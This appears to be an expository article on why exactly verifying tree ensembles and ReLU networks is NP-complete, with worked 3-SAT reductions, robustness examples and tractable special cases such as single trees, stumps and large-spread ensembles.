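# Neural network verification as satisfiability: the NP-completeness results for tree ensembles and neural networks

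## What it means to verify a trained model

Neural network verification means deciding whether a trained model satisfies a stated rule on every allowed input, not just the inputs that were tested. The field took its aims and many of its tools from software verification, where engineers try to prove that a program can never reach a bad state. Much of the interest dates from 2013, when researchers found that a negligible change to a picture can change an image classifier's output, even if the classifier has good test scores. The same question comes up for sums of decision trees, which are common in industry. For both kinds of model, verification is as hard as the classic logic problem of deciding whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is true for some choice of true and false for its variables.

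### Specifications and counterexamples

A specification is the rule to check. It consists of a set of allowed inputs and a condition that the model's output must meet on all of them. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked with 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes in the speed and course of the aircraft and of any intruder nearby, and outputs an advisory either to turn or to stay on course because the aircraft is clear of conflict. In one of their specifications, the allowed inputs are all the situations in which the intruder is sufficiently far away, and the condition is that the advisory be "clear of conflict". There are too many such situations to test one by one.

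A counterexample is an allowed input on which the model breaks the rule. Write $M$ for the model, $X$ for the set of allowed inputs and $C$ for the condition on the output. Then

$$\text{safe:}\quad C(M(x)) \text{ holds for every } x \in X$$

$$\text{unsafe:}\quad C(M(x)) \text{ fails for some } x \in X$$

The model is safe exactly when no counterexample exists, so a procedure that decides either question decides both. "Safe" here means only that the model satisfies this one specification, which may itself be badly chosen.

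Researchers often ask directly whether a counterexample exists. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) ask whether a network maps any input in one given set to an output in another. To verify a model this way, one makes the second set the bad outputs. Each set must be defined by linear inequalities, such as $2x_1 - x_2 \le 3$, that all hold together.

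The specification researchers study most is local robustness, which means that no input within a given distance of a given point gets a different label. The distance can be the largest change to any single feature, the straight-line distance, the sum of the absolute changes, or the number of features that differ. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, instead look for the nearest input with a different label. The model is locally robust at every distance shorter than the distance to that input. With ten possible labels, a counterexample is an input on which at least one of the nine other labels beats the original. A single list of inequalities that must all hold cannot express this condition, so researchers check each of the nine labels separately. Local robustness applies to one point at a time and does not guarantee that the original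 label there is correct.

A single counterexample, even one found by trial and error, proves that a model breaks a rule, but a million tests without a failure don't prove that it never does. This is why Sälzer and Lange class both testing and deliberate attacks as methods that cannot guarantee the absence of errors. A verifier is a program meant to give that guarantee. It is *sound* if it never declares a rule-breaking model safe, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer, either "safe" or an actual counterexample that anyone can confirm by running it through the model. A program can easily have one property without the other. One that replies "don't know" to everything is sound but not complete. One that tries every point on a coarse grid and reports "safe" if none of them fails always reaches an answer, but it is not sound, because a counterexample may lie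 between the grid points. The hardness results concern verifiers that are both sound and complete, usually called exact verifiers.

### Decision trees and their sums

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one input feature with a fixed threshold. Every path ends in a leaf that holds a number. A tree ensemble runs the same input through many trees and adds up the numbers. In the version Kantchelian and colleagues study, the label is positive if the sum is above zero and negative otherwise. Random forests and boosted trees are both ensembles of this kind, but they differ in how training grows the trees.

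Suppose a bank uses two small trees to decide on loans. The features are income and time in the current job, both scaled from 0 to 1. Tree 1 gives +2 if income is above 0.5, and −2 otherwise. Tree 2 gives −3 if income is above 0.7. Otherwise, it gives +1 if time in the job is above 0.4, and −1 if not. The bank approves a loan when the sum is positive.

| Income | Time in job | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Sum | Decision |
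|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0.4 or less | −2 | −1 | −3 | refuse |
| 0.5 or less | above 0.4 | −2 | +1 | −1 | refuse |
| above 0.5, up to 0.7 | 0.4 or less | +2 | −1 | +1 | approve |
| above 0.5, up to 0.7 | above 0.4 | +2 | +1 | +3 | approve |
| above 0.7 | any | +2 | −3 | −1 | refuse |

One possible specification is that every applicant with an income of at least 0.6 gets the loan. The model rejects an applicant with an income of 0.8, who is therefore a counterexample. Local robustness concerns changes around a single applicant, such as one with income 0.6 and time in job 0.5, whom the model approves. If distance is the largest change to either feature, the model is locally robust at this point for every distance below 0.1 but not at 0.1, because lowering income to 0.5 flips the decision and no smaller change does.

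The table was easy to fill in because there are only two trees. Even here, looking at each tree separately would not have given the right minimum. The true minimum is −3, although the lowest leaves of the two trees, −2 and −3, add up to −5. No applicant can reach both leaves, since that would take an income both below 0.5 and above 0.7. A verifier therefore has to work out which leaves a single input can reach together, and each added tree multiplies the number of combinations by its number of leaves. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have $8^{100}$ combinations, about $2 \times 10^{90}$, although many will be impossible.

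### ReLU networks

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (its bias), and applies a fixed function to the result $z$. In a rectified linear unit (ReLU), that function is $\max(0, z)$. A ReLU is active when $z$ is positive and outputs $z$; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Hidden layers are the layers of ReLUs between the input and the output, and the output layer only takes weighted sums. Depth here means the number of hidden layers, though some papers also count the input and output layers.

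Katz and colleagues use a tiny network as their running example, with one input $x$ and a single hidden layer of two ReLUs. The first ReLU computes $\max(0, x)$ and the second computes $\max(0, -x)$. The output is the first minus the second, which always equals $x$. If the network adds the two instead, it computes the absolute value $|x|$.

An input's activation pattern lists which ReLUs are active and which are inactive. In the tiny network, it is (active, inactive) for $x = 3$, (inactive, active) for $x = -3$, and (inactive, inactive) for $x = 0$. No input makes both ReLUs active. The specification for the $|x|$ version is that the output never exceeds 1 for inputs between −1 and 1. Each ReLU can reach 1 on these inputs, so adding their separate maxima gives a bound of 2, which is too high to confirm the specification. The bank's trees posed the same difficulty. The model is safe because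 at most one ReLU contributes to the output on any input.

An activation pattern specifies whether each ReLU copies its input or outputs zero. Once the pattern is fixed, the network becomes a linear formula, and a computer can quickly search for a counterexample with that pattern by solving a system of linear inequalities. Verification is hard because a network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ patterns. Each of the ACAS Xu networks has 300 ReLUs, and therefore up to $2^{300}$ patterns.

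### 3-SAT

The logic problem that both hardness proofs start from is 3-SAT. Its variables can each be true (1) or false (0). A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins three literals with "or", and a formula joins clauses with "and". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of 0s and 1s to the variables makes every clause true at once. If so, the formula is satisfiable. One small formula will serve as the example throughout:

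(a or b or c) and (not a or b or c) and (a or not b or c)

Setting a = b = 1 and c = 0 makes the formula true, because the literal a satisfies the first and third clauses and b satisfies the second. Setting all three variables to 0 makes it false. Only the first clause fails, since "not a" and "not b" satisfy the other two. Each clause rules out exactly one of the eight possible assignments, the one that makes all three of its literals false, so the three clauses leave five. With three variables there are eight possible clauses of this kind, and a formula containing all eight would be unsatisfiable.

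An assignment corresponds to an input in verification, and a satisfying assignment corresponds to a counterexample. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ assignments to consider, and clauses share variables much as the bank's trees share features.

### P, NP and coNP

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Complexity theorists usually call an algorithm "fast" if it runs in polynomial time.

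NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checked evidence, though finding that evidence may be laborious. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) compares this to a Sudoku puzzle, which can take a long time to solve but seconds to check. 3-SAT is in NP because a satisfying assignment is evidence of this kind. coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have such evidence. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" is in coNP, since a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no.

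Deciding whether a trained model has a counterexample is in NP. For a tree ensemble, the evidence is the counterexample itself, because running it through the trees takes time at most proportional to the size of the model. For ReLU networks, Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern instead, since an input made of real numbers need not have a short description. Deciding whether a model is safe is in coNP, because the same evidence proves that a model is unsafe. Nobody knows a form of short evidence that would work for every safe model, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists.

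A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the yes or no answer. If 3-SAT reduces to problem B, then a fast algorithm for B would also solve 3-SAT, so B is at least as hard as 3-SAT. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. Besides 3-SAT, the class includes planning the shortest tour through a list of cities and colouring a map with three colours. Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives another example, finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Fortnow counts tens of thousands of such problems, all reducible to each other, so a fast algorithm for any of them would give fast algorithms for all. To prove that a new problem is NP-complete, it is enough to show that it is in NP and to reduce 3-SAT to it. The proofs for trees and for networks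 both do this by building a formula into a model so that a counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Katz and colleagues write that *verifying* properties of networks is NP-complete, and many later papers do the same. Strictly, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, while deciding whether the model is safe is coNP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in coNP. The distinction doesn't affect running time, because an algorithm for one question can answer the other by flipping its final answer. But an unsafe model always has a short proof that it is unsafe, while a safe model may have no short proof of safety. In what follows, "checking a model is NP-complete" refers to the claim about counterexamples, and the safety question is called coNP-complete wherever the difference matters.

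### What follows from NP-completeness

If a problem is NP-complete, no algorithm solves all of its instances in polynomial time unless P = NP. This result concerns how worst-case running time grows with instance size, so it can't be used to predict how long a particular instance will take. Checking whether a given network meets a given specification may take only a second.

NP-completeness also does not mean that a problem needs exponential time. Many researchers used to assume that 3-SAT does, an assumption called the exponential-time hypothesis: for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps on formulas with $n$ variables. An algorithm that OpenAI published refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed within days.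 In both algorithms the exponent grows more slowly than $n$, but the running time still outgrows every polynomial, so they do not settle P versus NP. Lower bounds that rest on the hypothesis are no longer supported, but practice has not changed. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out from OpenAI's own parameters that its algorithm is exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which covers anything that fits in a computer. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), expects that no version of it will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, an established method for solving such formulas in practice.

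On 3 December 2026, Fortnow called whether P equals NP the biggest open question in mathematics. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that a proof of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP appeared in late November, and opinions about the main question have since diverged. Fortnow does not expect to live to see a proof, but Scott Aaronson, another theorist, whom Basu and Sabin quote, now feels that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

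For someone verifying a model, whether P equals NP may matter less than it seems. Even if P equals NP, the algorithm could be too slow to use. Fortnow points out that if P ≠ NP, solvers could still work well on the problems people care about. Right after their hardness proof, Kantchelian and colleagues likewise note that the tree ensembles produced by common training methods may be easy in practice, regardless of the worst case.

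## Why checking tree ensembles is NP-complete

Kantchelian and colleagues' 2016 proof takes less than a page. An input $x$ gets a positive label when $f(x)$, the sum of the trees' outputs on $x$, is greater than 0. The problem is to decide, given the trees, whether at least one input gets a positive label. This amounts to checking a simple specification that allows every input and requires the label to always be negative. Any $x$ with $f(x) > 0$ is a counterexample.

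The problem is in NP because a proposed counterexample can be checked in polynomial time by running it through the trees. The counterexample can also be kept short, as NP requires. The trees only compare features with thresholds, so replacing a value that has endless decimals with a short number on the same side of every threshold doesn't change the sum of the trees' outputs.

### One tree for each clause

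The other half of the proof is a reduction from 3-SAT. For a formula with $m$ clauses, the ensemble has one feature for each variable and one tree for each clause. A variable counts as true if its feature is above 0.5 and as false otherwise, so every input stands for exactly one assignment. For example, the input (0.9, 0.6, 0.2) stands for the assignment where a and b are true and c is false.

The tree for a clause tests the clause's three variables in turn. If a test shows that a literal is true, the path ends there in a leaf worth 1. On the only other path, all three literals are false, so the clause is false and the leaf is worth $-m$.

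The running formula, (a or b or c) and (not a or b or c) and (a or not b or c), has three clauses, so its false leaves are worth −3:

- Tree 1 gives +1 if a is above 0.5. If not, it gives +1 if b is above 0.5. If not, it gives +1 if c is above 0.5, and −3 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives +1 if a is *not* above 0.5. If it is, the tree goes on to b and c as in tree 1, with −3 if neither is above 0.5.
- Tree 3 gives +1 if a is above 0.5. If not, it gives +1 if b is *not* above 0.5. If b is above 0.5, it gives +1 if c is too, and −3 otherwise.

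At (0,0,0), tree 1 fails all three tests and gives −3. Tree 2 stops at its first test, because "not a" is true, and tree 3 stops at its second, because "not b" is true. The sum is −3 + 1 + 1 = −1. At (1,1,0), trees 1 and 3 stop at a, tree 2 stops at b, and the sum is 3. The full list of cases is short:

| a | b | c | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | negative |
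| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −3 | +1 | −1 | negative |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 | negative |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 | positive |
| any | any | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 | positive |

The positive rows cover the five assignments that satisfy the formula. In general, if an input makes $k$ of the $m$ clauses false, then $k$ trees give $-m$ and the other $m-k$ trees give 1:

$$f(x) = (m - k) - km = m - k(m+1)$$

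The sum is $m$ when $k = 0$ and −1 when $k = 1$, and each further false clause lowers it by $m+1$. An input with a positive label therefore exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. The translation is fast because a program can write down the $3m$ tests and $4m$ leaves in a single pass through the clauses. Since the problem is also in NP, it is NP-complete.

The difficulty is the same as in the bank's two trees, whose lowest leaves could not both apply to one applicant. Each clause tree can output 1 on its own, so the separate maxima always add up to $m$, whether or not the formula is satisfiable. To find out whether the ensemble can reach $m$, a verifier has to determine whether a single input can avoid the false leaf in every tree.

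### Why the false leaf has to be so large

The reduction would fail if the false leaf were −1. At (0,0,0), the running example would then give −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, a positive label for an assignment that breaks the first clause. With $k$ false clauses, the sum would be $m - 2k$, which is positive whenever fewer than half of the clauses are false.

If each clause has three different variables, some assignment satisfies at least seven-eighths of the $m$ clauses. Each clause is false under one of the eight settings of its variables, so an eighth of the clauses are false on average over all assignments, and at least one assignment makes no more than that false. With true leaves of 1 and false leaves of −1, the ensemble's sum on that assignment would be at least $7m/8 - m/8 = 3m/4$. Every such formula would then produce an ensemble with a positive output on some input, whether or not the formula was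 satisfiable. For example, the formula with all eight clauses on three variables is unsatisfiable because every assignment makes exactly one clause false. With false leaves of −1, the ensemble would give 7 − 1 = 6 on every input. With false leaves of −8, it gives 7 − 8 = −1 on every input, which is correctly negative for an unsatisfiable formula.

A single false clause must therefore outweigh all the true ones. A large leaf is one way to ensure this. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses clause trees with leaves 1 and 0, whose sum is $m$ if every clause holds and at most $m-1$ if not. Raising the threshold for a positive label from zero to just below $m$ would then let one false clause prevent a positive label without a large leaf.

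The construction is slightly different for a random forest in which every tree has one equal vote. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) gives a linear-time translation of any formula made of clauses into such a forest. The forest has one tree for each of the $k$ clauses, plus $k-1$ trees that always vote 0. A majority of the $2k-1$ trees is $k$ votes, so the forest outputs 1 only if every clause tree votes 1. The running formula has three clauses, so its forest has five trees, two of them constant, and (0,0,0) gets only two of the three votes it needs.

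### The nearest counterexample

Kantchelian and colleagues were mainly interested in finding the nearest input $x'$ whose label differs from that of a given input $x$, which they call the optimal evasion problem:

$$\text{minimise } d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{label}(x') \neq \text{label}(x)$$

The function $d$ can be any measure of distance. It may represent how hard it is for an attacker to change $x$. For example, the attacker may be a spammer who wants to get a message past a filter with small, easy edits.

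The closest counterexample depends on $d$. In the running example, if $d$ counts changed features, the counterexample closest to (0,0,0) is (0,0,1), because raising a or b alone leaves the label negative. If $d$ is the largest change to any single feature, all five satisfying assignments are equally close, because each requires raising at least one feature just above 0.5 and none requires raising any feature further.

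No choice of $d$ makes the problem easy, however. If a fast algorithm solved it for some $d$, we could use it to decide quickly whether a formula is satisfiable. We would first evaluate the formula's ensemble at the all-zeros input. If the label is positive, the formula is satisfiable. If it is negative, we would use the algorithm to find the nearest input with a positive label. Any input it returns gives a satisfying assignment, and if it finds none, the formula is unsatisfiable. Finding a counterexample at any distance is already hard, so the problem stays hard even if we accept an input up to a thousand times further away than the nearest.

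Some kinds of evasion were already known to be hard. Kantchelian and colleagues credit Stevens and Lowd (2013), in *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers*, with proving that evading ensembles of linear classifiers is NP-hard, including models built from the maximum of several weighted sums. (An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, but need not be in NP itself.) For trees, Cui, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal action extraction for random forests and boosted trees*, proved that it is NP-hard to move an input into a desired class at minimum cost. They wanted to tell people in medicine or business what to change to get a better outcome, rather than to evade a classifier.

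This argument needs clause trees with more than one test each. For trees with a single test, the difficulty of verification depends on how distance is measured. *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) proves NP-completeness for distances that add up changes across features. But if only the largest single change counts, a verifier can treat the features separately.

### Robustness around a single point

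So far, the check has covered all inputs. Local robustness concerns only inputs near a given point, but checking this smaller set is not necessarily easier, as the same ensemble shows.

The running example gives (0,0,0) a negative label. We can ask whether the model is locally robust there within the unit cube, the set of inputs whose features all lie between 0 and 1. Every assignment is a corner of this cube, so the restriction excludes none of them. The model is robust at (0,0,0) exactly when no corner gets a positive label, meaning the formula is unsatisfiable. This formula is satisfiable, so the model is not robust at (0,0,0), and (0,0,1) is a counterexample.

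For a general formula, setting every variable to false may satisfy it. The all-zeros input then gets a positive label, and we already know the formula is satisfiable. Otherwise the label is negative and the earlier argument applies. Deciding whether a tree ensemble is locally robust at a point is therefore coNP-complete, and deciding whether a counterexample exists near the point is NP-complete. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) similarly shows that, for random forests, it is coNP-complete to decide whether fixing the values of some features guarantees a positive label. The problem is coNP-complete even when no feature is fixed.

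The cube can be arbitrarily small. If distance is the largest change to any feature, the clause trees are trivially robust at the all-zeros input for every distance up to 0.5, because no test changes its outcome. At any distance above 0.5, all the assignments are within reach. If every test uses 0.005 instead of 0.5, they are within reach at any distance above 0.005. A bound on the size of the change makes checking easier only if it limits how many tests can change their outcome.

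### How ordinary the hard models are

Standard software for training trees can represent everything in the construction. The trees have depth three, each test compares one feature with a threshold, and the ensemble has two distinct leaf values. Trees this shallow are in normal use. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, ran their experiments on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths from 3 to 6. Kantchelian and colleagues used deeper trees than those in the construction to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. They trained one model of 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4 and a random forest of 80 trees with depths up to 22.

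*Optimization of Tree Ensembles* (2017) shows that maximising an ensemble's output is NP-hard even with trees of depth one and two, so hardness does not require depth three. The proof starts from the problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link has a chosen point on at least one end. Each point has a one-test tree that subtracts 1 if the point is chosen. Each link has a two-test tree that again uses a large leaf value to enforce the constraint: if neither end is chosen, it subtracts more than all the point trees combined could.

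Small changes to the clause trees give hardness proofs for other questions about ensembles. Chandra and colleagues study "glitches", where the output jumps one way and back again as a single feature rises slightly. An admissions model has a glitch if it rejects grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts 8.65. Chandra and colleagues prove that detecting glitches is NP-complete for trees of depth four by adding a test on one extra feature at the top of each clause tree. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) is about removing trees from an ensemble without changing any of its predictions. An ensemble that encodes an unsatisfiable formula can be reduced to a single tree that always answers "false", so finding the smallest equivalent ensemble is also NP-hard.

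The hard ensembles still look unlike trained ones, most obviously because the false leaf outweighs all the other trees combined. Boosting normally adds many small corrections. Kantchelian and colleagues trained their 1,000 boosted trees with a learning rate of 0.02, which shrinks each tree's contribution to a fiftieth. The equal-vote forest has no oversized leaf, but almost half its trees ignore the input, and training would be unlikely to produce them.

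A more important difference is probably how the trees relate to one another. Trained trees all fit the same data, so they tend to test the same informative features and agree on most inputs. The clause trees are instead built from a formula. Each clause determines which three features its tree tests and which combination it forbids, and a positive label requires every tree to agree. The proof doesn't supply a dataset from which a learning algorithm would grow such an ensemble, so it doesn't show how often training produces anything like one.

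The hardness also depends on having many trees with overlapping features. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that checks the robustness of a single tree in linear time.

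## Which tree ensembles can be checked quickly

Chen and colleagues' linear-time check of a single tree relies on the fact that the inputs reaching each leaf form a box, with one interval for each feature. They form a box because each test on the way to the leaf limits one feature to values above or below a threshold. To find the nearest counterexample, a program measures the distance from the given input to every box with a different label and keeps the smallest distance.

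### One tree

Take the second of the bank's two trees on its own, and suppose the bank approves a loan whenever this tree's output is positive. The tree has three leaves:

| Box | Income | Time in job | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | above 0.7 | any | −3 |
| B | 0.7 or less | above 0.4 | +1 |
| C | 0.7 or less | 0.4 or less | −1 |

An applicant with income 0.55 and time in job 0.8 is in box B and gets the loan. Moving to box A requires raising income by just over 0.15, and moving to box C requires reducing time in job by 0.4. The nearest counterexample is therefore in box A.

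An applicant with income 0.9 and time in job 0.1 is in box A, and only box B leads to approval. To reach it, the applicant must lower income by 0.2 and raise job time by just over 0.3. The distance is about 0.3 if only the largest change counts, 0.36 in a straight line, and 0.5 if the changes are added. The best move is the same in all three cases because a box limits each feature separately, so the smallest sufficient change to one feature never depends on another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use this in *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* to extend the single-tree check to all the usual distances.

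### Several trees as overlapping boxes

With several trees, a verifier has to choose one leaf from each tree so that all the chosen boxes overlap. Any input in the overlap reaches all of those leaves. The bank's trees have two and three leaves, which makes six pairs. Five of these pairs overlap and form the five rows of the bank's decision table. The sixth pair consists of the lowest leaf of each tree, and no input can reach both. To check local robustness, the verifier also discards every leaf whose box has no point within the allowed distance of the given input.

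If every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share at least one point. This is because each box allows an interval of values for each feature. For any one feature, the interval that starts last overlaps the one that ends first, so the last start comes before the first end, and the values in between belong to every interval. Picking such a value for each feature gives a point that lies in every box. Not all shapes have this property. The three sides of a triangle, for example, meet in pairs but have no point in common.

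Chen and colleagues use the property to turn verification into a graph problem. Each leaf becomes a node, and a link joins two leaves whose boxes overlap. A clique is a set of nodes in which every two are linked. Two leaves of the same tree never overlap, so a clique contains at most one leaf from each tree. If a clique has a leaf from every tree, a single input can reach all of its leaves. If the original label is negative, a counterexample exists exactly when the leaf values in some such clique add up to more than zero.

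Finding large cliques is itself NP-complete for graphs in general, so the translation doesn't remove the difficulty. It does help to show when the problem is small. For $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ features, Chen and colleagues prove that exact verification takes at most

$$\min\{O(n^K),\ O((2Kn)^d)\}$$

steps. This is polynomial if either the number of trees or the number of features is fixed.

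### Few trees or few features

The bound $n^K$ comes from trying every combination of one leaf from each tree. Three trees with eight leaves each have only 512 combinations, but the number grows exponentially with the number of trees, and this growth is probably unavoidable. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) studies closely related questions about explaining an ensemble's predictions, most of which take polynomial time for any fixed number of trees. It also proves that they are W[1]-hard, which means that the exponent has to grow with the number of trees unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

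With few features, a verifier can check a tree ensemble by trying one input from each region where the trees' tests all give the same results. The thresholds in the tests cut each feature into intervals, which divide the input space into these regions, called cells. A hundred trees with eight leaves each contain 700 tests. With two features, the tests create at most $351 \times 351 = 123{,}201$ cells, which a computer can try one by one, even though the leaves have $8^{100}$ combinations. With ten features, the maximum is about $3 \times 10^{18}$ cells. Small images of handwritten digits have 784 features, one for each pixel, so this method is impractical for them.

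### Trees with a single test

A decision stump is a tree with a single test. Since each stump tests only one feature, a verifier can group the stumps by feature and write the ensemble's score as a sum with one term per feature. The difficulty of verification then depends on which distance is used to measure changes to the input.

Suppose a model has three features, all currently 0, and a score of 5.5. Raising the first feature to 0.3 lowers the score by 5. Raising the second to 0.2 lowers it by 3, and so does raising the third to 0.2. A counterexample is an input with a negative score.

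If distance is the largest change to any one feature and the limit is 0.4, all three features can cross their thresholds at once, and the score falls to −5.5. The verifier finds the worst value of each feature separately and adds up the results. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses this method to compute the exact robustness of boosted stumps. If distance is the number of changed features, the verifier sorts the possible drops and takes the largest ones allowed. One change leaves a score of 0.5, and two lower it to −2.5.

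If the limit is again 0.4 but applies to the sum of the changes, changing the first feature uses 0.3 and leaves too little to change either of the others, so the score falls only to 0.5. Changing the second and third uses exactly 0.4 and brings the score to −0.5. A verifier that always chose the feature with the largest drop in score, or the largest drop per unit of change, would miss this counterexample.

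This is the knapsack problem, which means deciding whether some selection of items stays within a weight limit and reaches a target value. Wang and colleagues prove NP-completeness by turning each item into a stump. The item's weight determines the distance to the stump's threshold, and the item's value is the drop in score from crossing it. The same proof covers straight-line distance, with thresholds at the square roots of the weights.

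Knapsack is NP-complete, but it is hard only when the numbers are very precise. If every change to a feature is a multiple of 0.01 and the total change is limited to 0.4, a program can go through the features one at a time and record the lowest score for each of the roughly 40 possible totals. For arbitrary thresholds, Wang and colleagues round the changes in the attacker's favour. Their verifier then runs in polynomial time and stays sound, but it may fail to verify some robust models.

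Other specifications can be hard to check even for stumps. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove that checking sensitivity is NP-hard for trees of depth one. A model is sensitive if two inputs that differ only in certain features, such as a protected attribute, can get different labels. Local robustness fixes a starting point, while sensitivity lets the remaining features take any values. Finding a violation means choosing those values so that the score is close enough to zero for the protected attribute to flip its sign, and choosing numbers whose sum falls in a narrow range is another classic NP-complete problem.

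### Trees with thresholds far apart

Deeper trees become easy to check if no feature can affect two of them at once. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) train ensembles with this property in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*. An ensemble is "large-spread" if, whenever two different trees test the same feature, their thresholds are more than $2k$ apart, where $k$ is the largest allowed change. A feature that can move by $k$ in either direction covers a range of width $2k$, which is too narrow to include thresholds from two trees.

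Their example has three trees that test the same feature at 10, 12 and 17, and $k = 2$. If the feature is 11, an attacker can make the first tree err by lowering it to 10 or the second by raising it above 12. No single value does both, so at least two of the three trees always vote correctly. A verifier has to consider the first two trees together to discover this. The second and third trees don't need to be considered together, because their thresholds are 5 apart and no starting value is within 2 of both.

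In a large-spread ensemble, changes that fool different trees always involve different features, so an attacker can combine them without interference. If each of $m$ trees has one vote and $m$ is odd, the verifier proceeds as follows:

1. For each tree, find the smallest change that makes it vote wrongly, using the single-tree method.
2. Sort these changes by size and take the smallest $(m+1)/2$, which is just enough for a wrong majority.
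3. Compute the size of the combined change. The model is robust at this point exactly when that size is greater than $k$.

For an ensemble with $N$ nodes in total, this takes $O(N + m \log m)$ steps, whichever of the usual distances the attacker faces.

Ordinary training doesn't produce large-spread ensembles. In the random forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained, every pair of trees broke the large-spread condition, apparently because the trees reused the same important features and thresholds. Selecting a large-spread subset of a given size from a forest is also NP-hard. The researchers therefore add trees one at a time during training, favor those with the fewest conflicts, and push conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts.

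Requiring a large spread lowers accuracy on some tasks but not on others. The table compares ordinary random forests with large-spread ensembles, both with 101 trees of depth up to 6, at the largest $k$ tested on each task. "Robust" is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and still labels correctly when every feature can change by up to $k$. The table gives a range for this share where the verifier ran out of time on some inputs.

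| Task | $k$ | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust, ordinary | Robust, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| T-shirts and dresses | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| Malware | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

For malware, the error rate rises from 2% to 12%, which would be hard to accept in a working filter, although Calzavara and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as acceptable. A smaller $k$ raises accuracy on web spam to 91% at $k = 0.0002$, but it hardly helps with malware, where accuracy is still only 89% at $k = 0.005$.

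The large-spread ensemble was much faster to verify. Given ten minutes per image, the exact verifier SILVA could not decide 166 of about 4,200 digit test images for the ordinary forest. For the large-spread ensemble, Calzavara and colleagues' verifier decided every image in under a second and took 129 seconds in total.

Boosted trees are harder to treat this way because their outputs differ in size. An attacker may have to choose between a small change that barely moves the score and a larger one that moves it a lot, which is the knapsack problem again. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues) proves that checking large-spread boosted ensembles takes polynomial time if only the largest change counts toward the size of the attack, but is NP-hard if the changes add up. For the hard case, the paper gives an algorithm much like the knapsack method for stumps. Its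 algorithms are up to 100 times faster than existing verifiers for boosted trees.

### Exact search on any ensemble

Most ensembles in use have many trees, many features and thresholds close together, so an exact verifier has to search. Kantchelian and colleagues write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program and use a general-purpose solver to do the search. Such a program minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers.

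They illustrate the encoding with a single tree on two features, here called $u$ and $v$. The tree first tests whether $u < 2$. If so, it tests whether $u < 1$ and returns −2 if yes and +1 if no. Otherwise, it tests whether $v < 1$ and returns −1 if yes and +2 if no. The starting input is $u = 0$, $v = 3$, which reaches the leaf worth −2.

Each test gets a variable that is 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false: $p_1$ for $u < 1$, $p_2$ for $u < 2$ and $p_3$ for $v < 1$. Each leaf gets a variable, $l_1$ to $l_4$ from left to right, that is 1 for the leaf the input reaches and 0 for the others. For straight-line distance, the program is

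$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & 4 - p_1 - 3p_2 + 4p_3 \\
\text{subject to}\quad & p_1 \le p_2 \\
& l_1 + l_2 + l_3 + l_4 = 1 \\
& l_1 + l_2 = p_2 \\
& l_1 \le p_1 \le 1 - l_2 \\
& l_3 \le p_3 \le 1 - l_4 \\
& -2l_1 + l_2 - l_3 + 2l_4 \ge 0
\end{aligned}
$$

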